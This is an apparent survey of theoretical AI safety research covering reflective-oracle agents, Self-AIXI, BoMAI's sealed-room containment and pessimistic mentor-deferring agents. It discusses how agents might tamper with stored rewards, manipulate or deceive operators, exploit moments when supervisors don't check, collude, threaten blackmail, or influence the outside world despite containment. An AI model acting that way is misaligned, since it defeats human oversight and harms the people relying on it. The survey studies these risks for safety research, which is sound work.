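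In matching pennies, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads. The matcher asks the oracle whether $s_2$ is above 1/2, and the mismatcher asks whether $1-s_1$ is. If $s_2$ were above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always show tails and $s_2$ would be 0. Values below 1/2 lead to a similar contradiction. The only consistent solution is $s_1 = s_2 = \frac12$, the game's Nash equilibrium.

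Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that, for agents that choose this way, the oracle's answers to their queries are reflective if and only if the agents play a Nash equilibrium. The agents' model of the world does not need a list of players, because an opponent is just another program running in it.

### A class that contains its own best replies

Solomonoff's mixture is harder to compute than its hypotheses, but with a reflective oracle, a Bayesian mixture can be no harder to compute than the hypotheses in it. Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. They show that the Bayesian mixture over this class is also in the class, and that a program with the oracle can compute a Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture. The class includes every computable environment and, because the policy can be computed with the oracle,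 computable games in which some players are Bayesian agents that use the same class. The Bayes-optimal agent is a reflective version of AIXI, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor had proposed in 2015.

The oracle also removes AIXI's missing probability by assigning it to the possible percepts when a program may stop printing. Reflective AIXI therefore does not treat a program that stops printing as death with zero reward, although it can still consider environments that give zero reward forever.

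On-policy convergence now holds even when the environment contains other such agents, but a dogmatic prior can still keep them from playing well. In one example from the 2016 paper, two reflective Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads. Either agent could win every round by changing its strategy, the matcher by always showing heads or the mismatcher by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each agent's prior is dogmatic about its current strategy, so neither tries anything else. The matcher wins 2/3 of the rounds and the mismatcher wins 1/3, and they never approach an equilibrium, even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

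Agents that explore by Thompson sampling avoid this. In any computable game with any number of players, the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply tends to 1. The agents don't need to know the rules or even that other agents exist, and limit-computable policies can achieve this.

The 2016 paper also said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately covers Bayesian agents that know the repeated game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the paper gave no proof and did not construct the required class of strategies. They also drop the paper's condition that all the agents know the others are Bayesian.

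In their 2025 paper, the class is all strategies that a program with the oracle can compute. The paper then builds a mixture of these strategies. For each strategy in the class, the mixture gives every possible line of play at least a fixed share of the probability that the strategy gives it. The weights may add up to less than 1, so the program that computes the mixture queries the oracle about itself to fill in the rest. Each player uses this mixture to predict every opponent. The best replies are also in the class, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies and play becomes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present round end up showing heads about half the time. A Bayesian agent never needs to randomize, but these players do because the oracle breaks their ties.

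The class violates Nachbar's third condition. It contains a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle for the $t$-th program's action and takes the opposite one. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program on the list, so in some round it takes an action that the contrary strategy gives zero probability.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs must be computable. Programs can calculate only countably many payoffs with any given oracle, and a draw from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of landing on one of them. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's free choices about programs that never halt affect the mixture and can make two actions exactly equal in value. Exact maximizers therefore converge in matching pennies because of ties that small random changes to the payoffs would destroy.

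### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future actions from its past ones instead of assuming, as AIXI does, that they will be the best available. It chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}a),$$

where $\xi$ is its mixture over environments and $\zeta$ is a mixture over policies that serves as a forecast of its own behaviour. It optimizes only the present action and needs no search through future plans. Wyeth and colleagues compare it to practical systems that train a model on the results of expensive searches and then use the model to guide their choices.

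Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, assuming that the class of policies it uses to predict itself contains its own policy. They did not construct such a class, but the policies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle form one. The argument also requires Self-AIXI's policy to behave reasonably in situations it does not normally reach. Nobody has shown this for any pair of policy and environment classes, so whether Self-AIXI converges to AIXI is still open.

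Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and others, instead predict actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does, so their own choices can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper replaces the reflective oracle with a "reflective universal inductor", which can predict universes containing agents that use the same inductor.

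They argue that this allows cooperation that is unavailable to ordinary game-theoretic players. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6, mutual defection pays 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent that considers its opponent's choice independent of its own always defects. Suppose instead that it expects the opponent to make the same choice as itself with probability $c$, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating is then worth $0.6c$ and defecting $0.2c + (1-c)$, so the agent cooperates if

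$$c > \frac57 \approx 0.71.$$

Two exact copies have $c = 1$ and cooperate. They follow evidential decision theory, which picks the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that under a Solomonoff-style prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. Describing one agent and reusing the description takes fewer bits than describing two unrelated agents, so the prior gives more weight to worlds with similar agents in them. It is therefore reasonable to expect similarity, but "some information" may be far less than the 71% that the example requires.

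If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, an agent that always defects gets no data on how often others would have cooperated if it had. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

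### How much of this needs an incomputable oracle

A program can construct a reflective oracle for a finite set of $n$ queries if each program in those queries calls the oracle at most $B$ times, and only on queries in the set. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn such a set into a finite game with $n(2B+1)$ players, each with two actions. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives consistent answers.

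For the contrary program, one query and one call give a game with three players. The probability that the main player chooses 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second player supplies the answer that the program receives. The third plays a variant of matching pennies against the second, which forces the second to choose 1 as often as the main player does. The main player's payoff is 1/2 for choosing 0 and, for choosing 1, the probability that the program prints 1. In equilibrium the main player is indifferent between the two choices, so the program prints 1 with probability 1/2.

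Agents can therefore predict each other consistently without Solomonoff induction or anything else incomputable. For a finite game, the oracle gives the same result as the mixed equilibria that game theorists have used since John Nash's work in 1950. The cooperation example also needs only elementary arithmetic.

The oracle matters for agents with no limit on computation. A single oracle covers all programs, including those that may never halt or that query it an unlimited number of times, and it lets players learn about opponents from a class that contains every computable strategy. These theorems depend on the oracle, which is incomputable. They also depend on realizability, because the oracle's purpose is to put the other agents into the hypothesis class.

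### The choice hidden in the oracle

Many games have several equilibria, and the same agents can play different ones depending on the oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each chooses left or right, with a reward of 1 if they choose the same side. Each driver asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to choose right. The oracle may answer so that both always choose left, both always choose right, or each chooses at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

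The proofs thus assume that the players already share a way of choosing between equilibria. If one driver's oracle selected left and the other's selected right, the drivers would collide every time, even though each oracle would be consistent on its own. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

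Two designers could also agree beforehand to run the same search for a limit-computable oracle, with the queries in the same order. Their agents would then converge to the same answers, but only because of that agreement, and with no bound on how long it would take.

Even agents that share an oracle may behave unsafely. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing its strategy, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with independent choices, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If an agent maximizes its reward by tampering with its sensors, better predictions make the tampering more effective, since the agent could learn when its supervisor is unlikely to check. Similar agents could also cause harm by cooperating if they share an interest in controlling their rewards.

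Another weakness of the convergence theorem for unknown games is that a trap leaving every Thompson sampler with zero reward forever counts as a Nash equilibrium, since no change of strategy helps.

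## Boxed myopic agents and the proof that they become unambitious

A reward maximizer that cares only about its next few rewards has little to gain from taking over the world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) use this idea to design BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They prove that, under certain assumptions, it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, without any incentive to gain power in the outside world. They published a revised journal version in 2021 as *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*.

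### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts $m$ steps. BoMAI maximizes the total reward of the current episode and gives later episodes no weight.

The operator can leave by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and sets the reward for every remaining step to 0. A new episode begins only when an operator starts one, and the door then locks again.

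Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work pays 0.8 per step. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after the third step and carry out some plan outside, it gets 2.4 points instead of 8. Even if the plan gives BoMAI control of the world, it earns no more reward, because the episode ended when the operator left. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious because affecting the outside world does not help it reach its goal. BoMAI may still seek power inside the room, for example by manipulating the operator into giving high rewards.

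The operator's presence lets BoMAI work on tasks that no program can score, such as proposing a research agenda, but is not a safety measure.

The argument requires a room that no information can leave during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch one in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into a vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

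### Why a correct causal diagram is not enough

In the causal diagram of this set-up, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world and back to the same episode's rewards. But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards are produced, and it may learn a false explanation that fits all its data.

The computer stores the operator's rewards in memory, which someone could change later. Suppose honest work earns BoMAI 0.8 points per step. BoMAI could work honestly for nine steps, then use the tenth to trick the operator into starting a process, once outside the room, that overwrites all ten stored rewards with 1s. If reward is the number the operator enters, and the trick itself earns nothing, this plan earns 7.2 points, compared with 8 for ten honest steps. If reward is the number finally stored in memory, the plan earns 10.

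Until someone tampers with the memory, past rewards cannot distinguish these hypotheses, just as they could not distinguish the number on the magic box from the number the camera sees. The sealed room makes outside power useless to the agent, but the agent also has to believe this, so Cohen and colleagues add a prior that favours the right hypothesis.

### How BoMAI chooses its actions

BoMAI keeps a prior over a countable class of environments, which Cohen and colleagues call world-models. AIXI plans with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, but BoMAI uses only the most probable one. At the start of episode $i$ it picks

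$$\hat\nu^{(i)} \in \arg\max_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<i}),$$

where $h_{<i}$ is the history of all earlier episodes, and follows the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes the episode's expected reward in that environment.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions instead. The mentor is a different person from the operator. BoMAI also keeps a prior over policies that the mentor might be following, and it calls on the mentor in episode $i$ with probability

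$$p_i = \min\{1, \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a positive constant and $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the expected information gain, which measures how far a mentor-led episode would shift BoMAI's beliefs about the environment and the mentor. It is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones.

For example, let $\eta = \frac12$ and suppose that BoMAI has two equally likely hypotheses. If a mentor-led episode would reveal which is true, the expected information gain is 1 bit, so the mentor takes over with probability 1/2. If BoMAI is already 99% sure of one hypothesis, the expected gain is about 0.08 bits and the probability is about 4%.

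In the online discussion of a draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), Cohen explains that BoMAI does not explore by itself because the automatic methods he had considered explored too much to be safe, like the asymptotically optimal agents that have to explore every trap.

### Less and less help from the mentor

All the results about BoMAI's performance assume that the true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$ are in its classes, and that its prior has finite entropy, meaning that it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. The limited-exploration theorem then states that

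$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^\infty p_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)},$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior.

The mentor leads episode $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the expected gain from such an episode is at least $p_i/\eta$, so episode $i$ has an expected gain of at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The total gain over all episodes cannot exceed BoMAI's initial uncertainty. This argument averages over all of BoMAI's hypotheses, and the true pair has only a share $w(\pi^h)w(\mu)$ of the average, so the bound for the real world is the averaged bound divided by that share.

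The bound can be very large. With $\eta = 1$, 10 bits of entropy and a combined weight of $2^{-20}$ for the truth, it is about 10 million, which still allows a billion episodes that each have a 10% chance of the mentor taking over.

The theorem also doesn't imply that requests to the mentor will ever stop completely. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, the squares would have a finite sum but the probabilities would not, so the requests would continue indefinitely, though rarely, with about 14 in the first million episodes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the designers could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, which would end any guarantee of further improvement.

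### Matching the mentor

The second theorem states that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually never falls more than any chosen $\varepsilon$ below what the mentor would get. The proof compares four values:

$$V^{\pi^*}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*}_{\hat\nu} \ge V^{\pi^h}_{\hat\nu} \approx V^{\pi^h}_\mu.$$

The inequality in the middle holds because $\pi^*$ is the best policy according to BoMAI's model. The approximation on the left is on-policy convergence, which Hutter proved in 2009 for predictors that use the single most probable hypothesis.

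The approximation on the right is harder to prove, because BoMAI rarely follows the mentor's policy and might keep a wrong model of it. But if its model of a mentor-led episode is wrong, it would learn something from one, so the expected information gain cannot be close to zero. The limited-exploration theorem shows that this gain tends to zero, so the error must too.

This part of the proof gives only a weak guarantee at any particular time. Suppose the model is wrong by 0.1 about the probability of some mentor-led episode, $\eta$ is 1, and the true pair's weight never falls below 0.1. The proof then guarantees only that the mentor takes over with probability at least 1 in 8 million. BoMAI cannot calculate its error from its expected gain, because that requires the true pair's weight, which it doesn't have.

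The theorem also compares both policies from the same history. If BoMAI has permanently angered its operator, the theorem compares it with a mentor facing the same angry operator, not with one who would have avoided angering the operator. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far surpass humans because it would learn more from its observations than any person does, but they present this as speculation.

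### A prior that penalizes memory

Cohen and colleagues restrict the programs that BoMAI uses as hypotheses to favour the right model of reward. During an episode, each program reads actions and prints percepts, but can use only a working tape of $\ell$ cells. Between episodes, it can also use an unlimited tape, but cannot print anything.

A program that models the room correctly can pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode and compute afterwards what happened there. During the episode, it needs only enough memory to simulate the room, which has finitely many states. A program whose rewards depend on what an action causes outside the room must simulate those events before it outputs the rewards, which takes more memory.

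The prior multiplies a program's weight by $\beta$ for every cell it uses, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\beta = \frac12$, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts about a million ($2^{20}$) times less likely. Evidence can outweigh this penalty. If the larger model predicts better by one bit per episode, the two models become equally likely after 20 episodes. If both predict equally well, as the two models of reward do before any tampering, the ratio stays at about a million to one.

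The 2020 version counts only the cells on the tape and does not specify the rest of the prior. But a program can also store information in the machine's internal states, and doubling the number of states $S$ is equivalent to adding a cell. The 2021 version therefore uses

$$w \propto \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. Cohen and colleagues prove that this prior has finite entropy, as the limited-exploration theorem requires. The usual universal prior with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ would not do, because its entropy is infinite.

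### Benign models

BoMAI's models are programs that print numbers, so Cohen and colleagues need to define what a model's reward stands for in the real world. They say that a model "models" a feature of the world if, for every sequence of actions, the model's rewards have the same probability distribution as the feature. The feature could be the number that the operator types or the number that a memory cell contains the next morning. Maximizing reward in such a model amounts to maximizing that feature in reality.

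A model is benign if it models some feature that does not depend on anything the current episode's actions have influenced outside the room. The number the operator types is such a feature, but what the memory cell holds the next morning is not, since the agent could influence it through what the operator does after leaving. A model whose reward matches no recognizable feature is also not benign. Cohen and colleagues assume that the state of the real world is well defined, and acknowledge that making all this mathematically precise would be an enormous project.

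An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to act on the outside world. The proof that BoMAI ends up planning with one relies on the space requirements assumption, which is that any non-benign model uses more memory than the true environment $\mu$ if, from some episode onward, it predicts the consequences of BoMAI's actual policy accurately enough.

The proof combines this assumption with two facts. BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires, and the probability that it eventually uses no more memory than $\mu$ approaches 1 as $\beta$ goes to 0. A non-benign model cannot meet both conditions, so the probability that BoMAI's model is eventually benign also approaches 1.

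The claim about memory follows from a standard property of Bayes' rule. In a world that follows $\mu$, the combined weight of all models that need more memory than $\mu$ has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever growing by a factor of $c$ relative to the weight of $\mu$. If these models start with a thousandth of the weight of $\mu$, they have at most a 0.1% chance of ever matching it. This bound covers BoMAI's whole lifetime, so the word "eventually" in the theorem is needed only because the model takes time to become accurate.

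### What the penalty costs

The designer can't tell from the theorem how small $\beta$ has to be. Suppose the 2020 prior gives the machine behind $\mu$ a share of $2^{-30}$ of the weight at each tape length. Then $\beta$ must be about one in a trillion for all the models with more memory to start with a combined weight one thousandth that of $\mu$. The designer would have to know this share or guess a low value for it.

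Such a small $\beta$ also slows learning, because BoMAI needs 40 bits of evidence to accept each additional cell. If an accurate model of the room and operator takes 1,000 more cells than a crude one, BoMAI may keep using the crude one until the evidence favors the accurate one by 40,000 bits. The space requirements assumption does not apply to the crude model, which is not accurate enough. A stronger penalty thus makes eventual safety more certain but can delay it.

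### How strong the premises are

Realizability is a demanding assumption here. Events outside the room can change how the operator behaves in the next episode, so the true environment includes the outside world, and BoMAI's hypotheses must include a program that simulates all of it. The room must also be as well sealed as its designers think. If an action could affect the outside world and that effect could return to influence the same episode's rewards, the true environment would not be benign, and learning it would give BoMAI a reason to intervene there.

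The space requirements assumption is plausible when two models differ only in that one also simulates the outside world. But it compares $\mu$ with every model that is accurate about what BoMAI actually does, and such a model can be wrong about everything else. The proof does not exclude a model that saves memory by leaving out how the operator reacts to questions BoMAI never asks, and uses part of that memory for a false rule about rewards from outside.

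A commenter on the draft described a similar model, which predicts correctly only for the actions it favours and saves computation by reporting zero reward for the rest. Cohen replied that if the model favoured these actions for their effects outside the box, the draft's assumption would exclude it, because working out those effects takes extra computation. This reply relies on the same intuition as the assumption.

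The empirical support is thin. Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each. They used the width of the network's largest layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables describing the task as a proxy for the size of the environment. Larger tasks tended to have wider networks, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 400 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables had 1,600 units, and a task with three had only 8. These networks choose actions and may not model the environment at all. Cohen and colleagues say they do not claim to settle the matter, and that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

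They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, which they describe as normal for results in computer science. The assumption matters more than usual here because an agent planning with a non-benign model would try to bring about tampering. Suppose BoMAI uses such a model early on and gets someone to overwrite its stored rewards. Its records would then show rewards of 1, which would confirm the non-benign model, and the theorem would no longer apply.

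Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the time before the guarantee begins. BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate repeatedly. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because ordinary door openings do not distinguish the two models of reward. Under both, leaving early brings zero reward unless someone later changes the memory.

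### Objections and changes to the design

The prior in the 2019 draft penalized computation time instead of memory. Cohen offered prizes for the best comments on the draft, and Paul Christiano won one for an objection to this prior. He pointed out that a model running the true physics would need at least $10^{15}$ steps per episode and would start with almost no weight. A model that stored precomputed predictions for the first $N$ episodes in a table would be only slightly longer and far faster, so it would outweigh the true physics for more episodes than anyone could ever run. Cohen conceded the point and changed the prior, and later replaced it with the memory penalty. The new prior also removed the draft's requirement that the operator pass through a chamber that erased all memory of the episode.

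Christiano also questioned what the theorem adds. If a false model leads BoMAI to tamper with its memory and the tampering fails, the model loses weight. This can happen only finitely often, so an agent would become safe in the limit even without a special safety mechanism, if nothing irreversible went wrong first. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof in which the agent becomes safe without trying dangerous plans and seeing them fail. The memory penalty achieves this by lowering the weight of non-benign models before BoMAI acts on them, though the proof still covers only accurate models.

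The researcher Wei Dai asked what BoMAI would tell an operator who described symptoms and wanted to know whether they needed emergency treatment. If BoMAI says yes, the operator will leave and BoMAI will get no more reward, so it will say no even when the right answer is yes. Cohen accepted that BoMAI is suited only to tasks that the operator can reward without leaving the room. Dai and Christiano both objected that even on such tasks, BoMAI will give answers that look good to the operator but may not be good.

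Cohen and colleagues reply that a deceptive but unambitious agent leaves people time to correct it. For example, new operators could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its last proposal. The 2021 version adds two variants that build on this idea. In one, two agents in the same room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent tries to make the operator better at forecasting. The operator states a probability for a future event, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave the actual outcome. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the score from about $-0.69$ to $-0.11$. This agent still needs the box, because otherwise it could raise its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

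Dai worried most about side effects. An agent trying to win over its operator might produce extremely persuasive false ideas, which the operator could spread after leaving. The agent would not intend this but would have no reason to prevent it. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely because nothing in the system optimizes for one, while Dai thought that an idea built to persuade one person might well persuade others. The theorem does not resolve this disagreement because it concerns only the agent's incentives.

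Another worry is that BoMAI could use blackmail, threatening to cause damage in the outside world unless it gets high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

The discussion also covered the simulated beings from Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign. He noted that the theorem allows them to cause trouble any finite number of times. The memory penalty only partially protects against this, because a program can compute without limit between episodes. The beings could plan then and keep only short instructions for the episode itself.

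### Which steps need the universal class

Each proof requires a countable class that contains the truth, but none requires the class to be universal.

| Result | What the proof uses |
|---|---|
| Limited exploration | Countable classes containing $\mu$ and the mentor's policy; a prior with finite entropy |
| Reward at least equal to the mentor's | The same, plus exact planning within the episode |
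| No lasting preference for models with more memory than $\mu$ | A countable class containing $\mu$; a small enough $\beta$ |
| Eventually benign model | The same, plus the space requirements assumption |

A program can do everything BoMAI does if the model class is a finite list of computable models. For example, suppose the class contains only the two models of reward from the sealed room, with $\beta = \frac12$ and 20 extra cells for the model in which reward is the number finally stored. BoMAI plans with the other, benign model from the first episode and never switches, because the data do not favour either one. Its preference for the benign model comes from the memory penalty and does not depend on incomputability.

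No program can carry out BoMAI's calculations exactly with the full class of hypotheses, because a hypothesis may compute forever between episodes, and no program can tell in general whether it will ever start the next one. BoMAI's definition treats a hypothesis that never starts the next episode as giving empty observations and zero reward from then on, so its probabilities still sum to one.

Using only the most probable model also removes a small incentive to tamper that a mixture would leave. If BoMAI averaged the two models, it would give tampering a weight of one in a million. In a ten-step episode, this could add at most a hundred-thousandth of a point to a plan's value, which would matter only if the plan otherwise gave up almost no reward.

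A designer who could list the models by hand would not need a memory penalty, because they could leave out the model with the stored rewards. The penalty is useful when the class is too large for anyone to inspect, and a class certain to contain the true environment will usually be that large.

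## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

BoMAI's safety depends on confining it to a room that no information can leave. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead describes an agent that can act in the open world and plan over an infinite future. The agent assumes the worst case among the hypotheses it considers plausible and leaves exploration to a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause a given event for the first time, even if its designers don't know how to define that event.

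### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a countable class of world-models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks them by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$ is the set it keeps, its policy is

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

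The agent therefore values each policy by the reward it would earn in the least favourable world-model in the set. A higher $\beta$ adds less likely models to the set, making the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose a delivery robot can take the road or a shortcut across a frozen lake, and has three world-models:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the road | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
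| Solid ice | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cracked ice | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Thin ice | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward values the shortcut at $0.7\times0.9 + 0.25\times0.2 = 0.68$ and takes it. With $\beta = 0.9$, the pessimistic agent keeps the models with solid and cracked ice, which have a combined weight of 0.95. Its worst case for the shortcut is 0.2, so it takes the road. With $\beta = 0.6$, it would keep only the model with solid ice and take the shortcut across the lake.

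An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it may ask the mentor to choose an action. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model from its posterior, and one mentor-model from a separate posterior over the policies that the mentor might be following. Let $X$ be the value of that mentor-model in that world-model, and $Y$ the agent's own worst-case value. The agent asks if

$$X > Y + Z,$$

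where $Z$ is a positive random number drawn afresh each time, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever $Y = 0$, which means that every policy has a worst case of zero.

In the example, $Y$ is 0.5. Suppose the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to take the road or the shortcut. $X$ is above 0.5 only when the robot draws both solid ice and a mentor who takes the shortcut, which happens with probability $0.7\times0.5 = 0.35$. $Z$ is then below the gap of 0.4 with probability 0.2, so the robot asks 7% of the time. If the mentor sends it across the lake and the ice holds, the robot gives less weight to the two pessimistic models and may later cross without asking.

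### At least as good as the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ are in the agent's classes, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive number. They prove that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_t \to 0,$$

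where $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent asks at step $t$. In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the agent almost stops asking.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the mentor's policy keeps an advantage of some fixed size. The probability that the agent asks the mentor then stays above some positive level, so the agent repeatedly sees the mentor act for $k$ steps in a row. Every world-model in the top set must come to predict those $k$ steps correctly, so the remaining advantage has to come from later rewards. This holds for every $k$, but when $k is large enough, discounting makes those later rewards worth less than the assumed advantage, which is a contradiction.

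No convergence rate is given for either limit. The comparison also starts both policies from the same history, as it does for BoMAI, so an agent that has fallen into a trap only needs to match a mentor in the same trap. The performance theorem is therefore of little use without another theorem showing that the agent avoids traps.

Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to do better than many human mentors. Their informal argument is that people often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, while an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ should exploit most of them.

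### The proof that the agent respects precedent

Let $E$ be an event that a program can recognize from the history and the next action, such as an action that opens a dam. The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem states that, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never takes an action that makes $E$ happen for the first time. The mentor may still do so. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment.

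The proof uses $\mu_E$, an altered copy of the true environment $\mu$ that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the copy relative to the original. No evidence can change their relative weight until $E$ happens.

The top set has a combined weight above $\beta$, so it must include every model whose weight exceeds $1-\beta$. While $\mu_E$ has that much weight, every policy that would cause $E$ at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value and asks the mentor if there is none, so it does not cause $E$ itself.

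The remaining danger is that misleading evidence could lower the weight of $\mu$, and with it the weight of $\mu_E$. The bound behind BoMAI's memory penalty also applies here, so the weight of $\mu$ has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever falling to $1/c$ of its starting value.

Suppose $w(\mu) = 0.001$, $c_E = 0.01$, and the designer accepts a 5% risk of failure. The weight of $\mu$ has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.00005, a twentieth of 0.001. If it never falls that far, the weight of $\mu_E$ stays above $0.01\times0.00005 = 5\times10^{-7}$, so $\beta$ must be within $5\times10^{-7}$ of 1.

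Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor takes every action can raise the weight of $\mu$ before the agent takes over. If the weight reaches 0.5, the same calculation allows $\beta = 0.99975$. But such a period does not change $c_E$, because both models explain the mentor's actions equally well unless $E$ happens.

The designers do not have to describe $E$, but each bit needed to describe it halves $c_E$. If the patch that turns $\mu$ into $\mu_E$ takes 7 bits, $c_E$ is about 0.01. If it takes 100 bits, $c_E$ is about $10^{-30}$, and with the original prior, $\beta$ must be within about $4\times10^{-35}$ of 1. A catastrophe that is hard to define in terms of the agent's percepts and actions may need a long patch. For any given $\beta$, the agent must ignore copies that react to sufficiently complicated events, because if every event were protected, it could never do anything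 new without the mentor.

Tampering with the reward signal for the first time is one such event. The theorem therefore covers wireheading if a program can recognize the tampering and $\beta$ is high enough. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a pessimistic agent has no reason to tamper if it keeps both the distal and the proximal model of its reward, because it will value tampering at the lower of the two predictions.

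### A mentor who flips coins

The agent does not become a copy of its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1, although Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether it would. In their counterexample, the agent chooses at each step between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 3/4.

In the limit, the agent's value can't stay below 3/4. Suppose it alternated between tails and heads with $\gamma = 0.9$. Just before each tails, its value would be

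$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} \approx 0.737,$$

which is too low. After any tails it must therefore choose heads more than half the time over some limited stretch, and its long-run share of heads stays above one half by a margin that does not depend on $\beta$. A patient observer can always tell the two apart.

Let $E$ be the event that an observer, comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one, becomes 99% certain of the bias. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause $E$. With the agent in charge, $E$ happens with probability 1 if the bias the observer considers is small enough. But the safety theorem also applies to $E$, so for $\beta$ close enough to 1 the agent will probably not choose the action that finally causes it. Both theorems can hold only if the mentor usually chooses that action. An agent can thus create most of the conditions for an unprecedented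 event and leave the final step to a mentor who may not realize how close the event is.

### Which assumptions the safety theorem uses

The proof uses closure under alteration to get $\mu_E$ into the class and realizability to keep its weight from falling too far. It does not use the universal class. Cohen and Hutter state the theorem for classes of world-models computable within limits on time and memory, such as polynomial time. If checking for $E$ takes little enough computation, the altered copy stays within the same limits. They add that any class containing the right altered copies would work.

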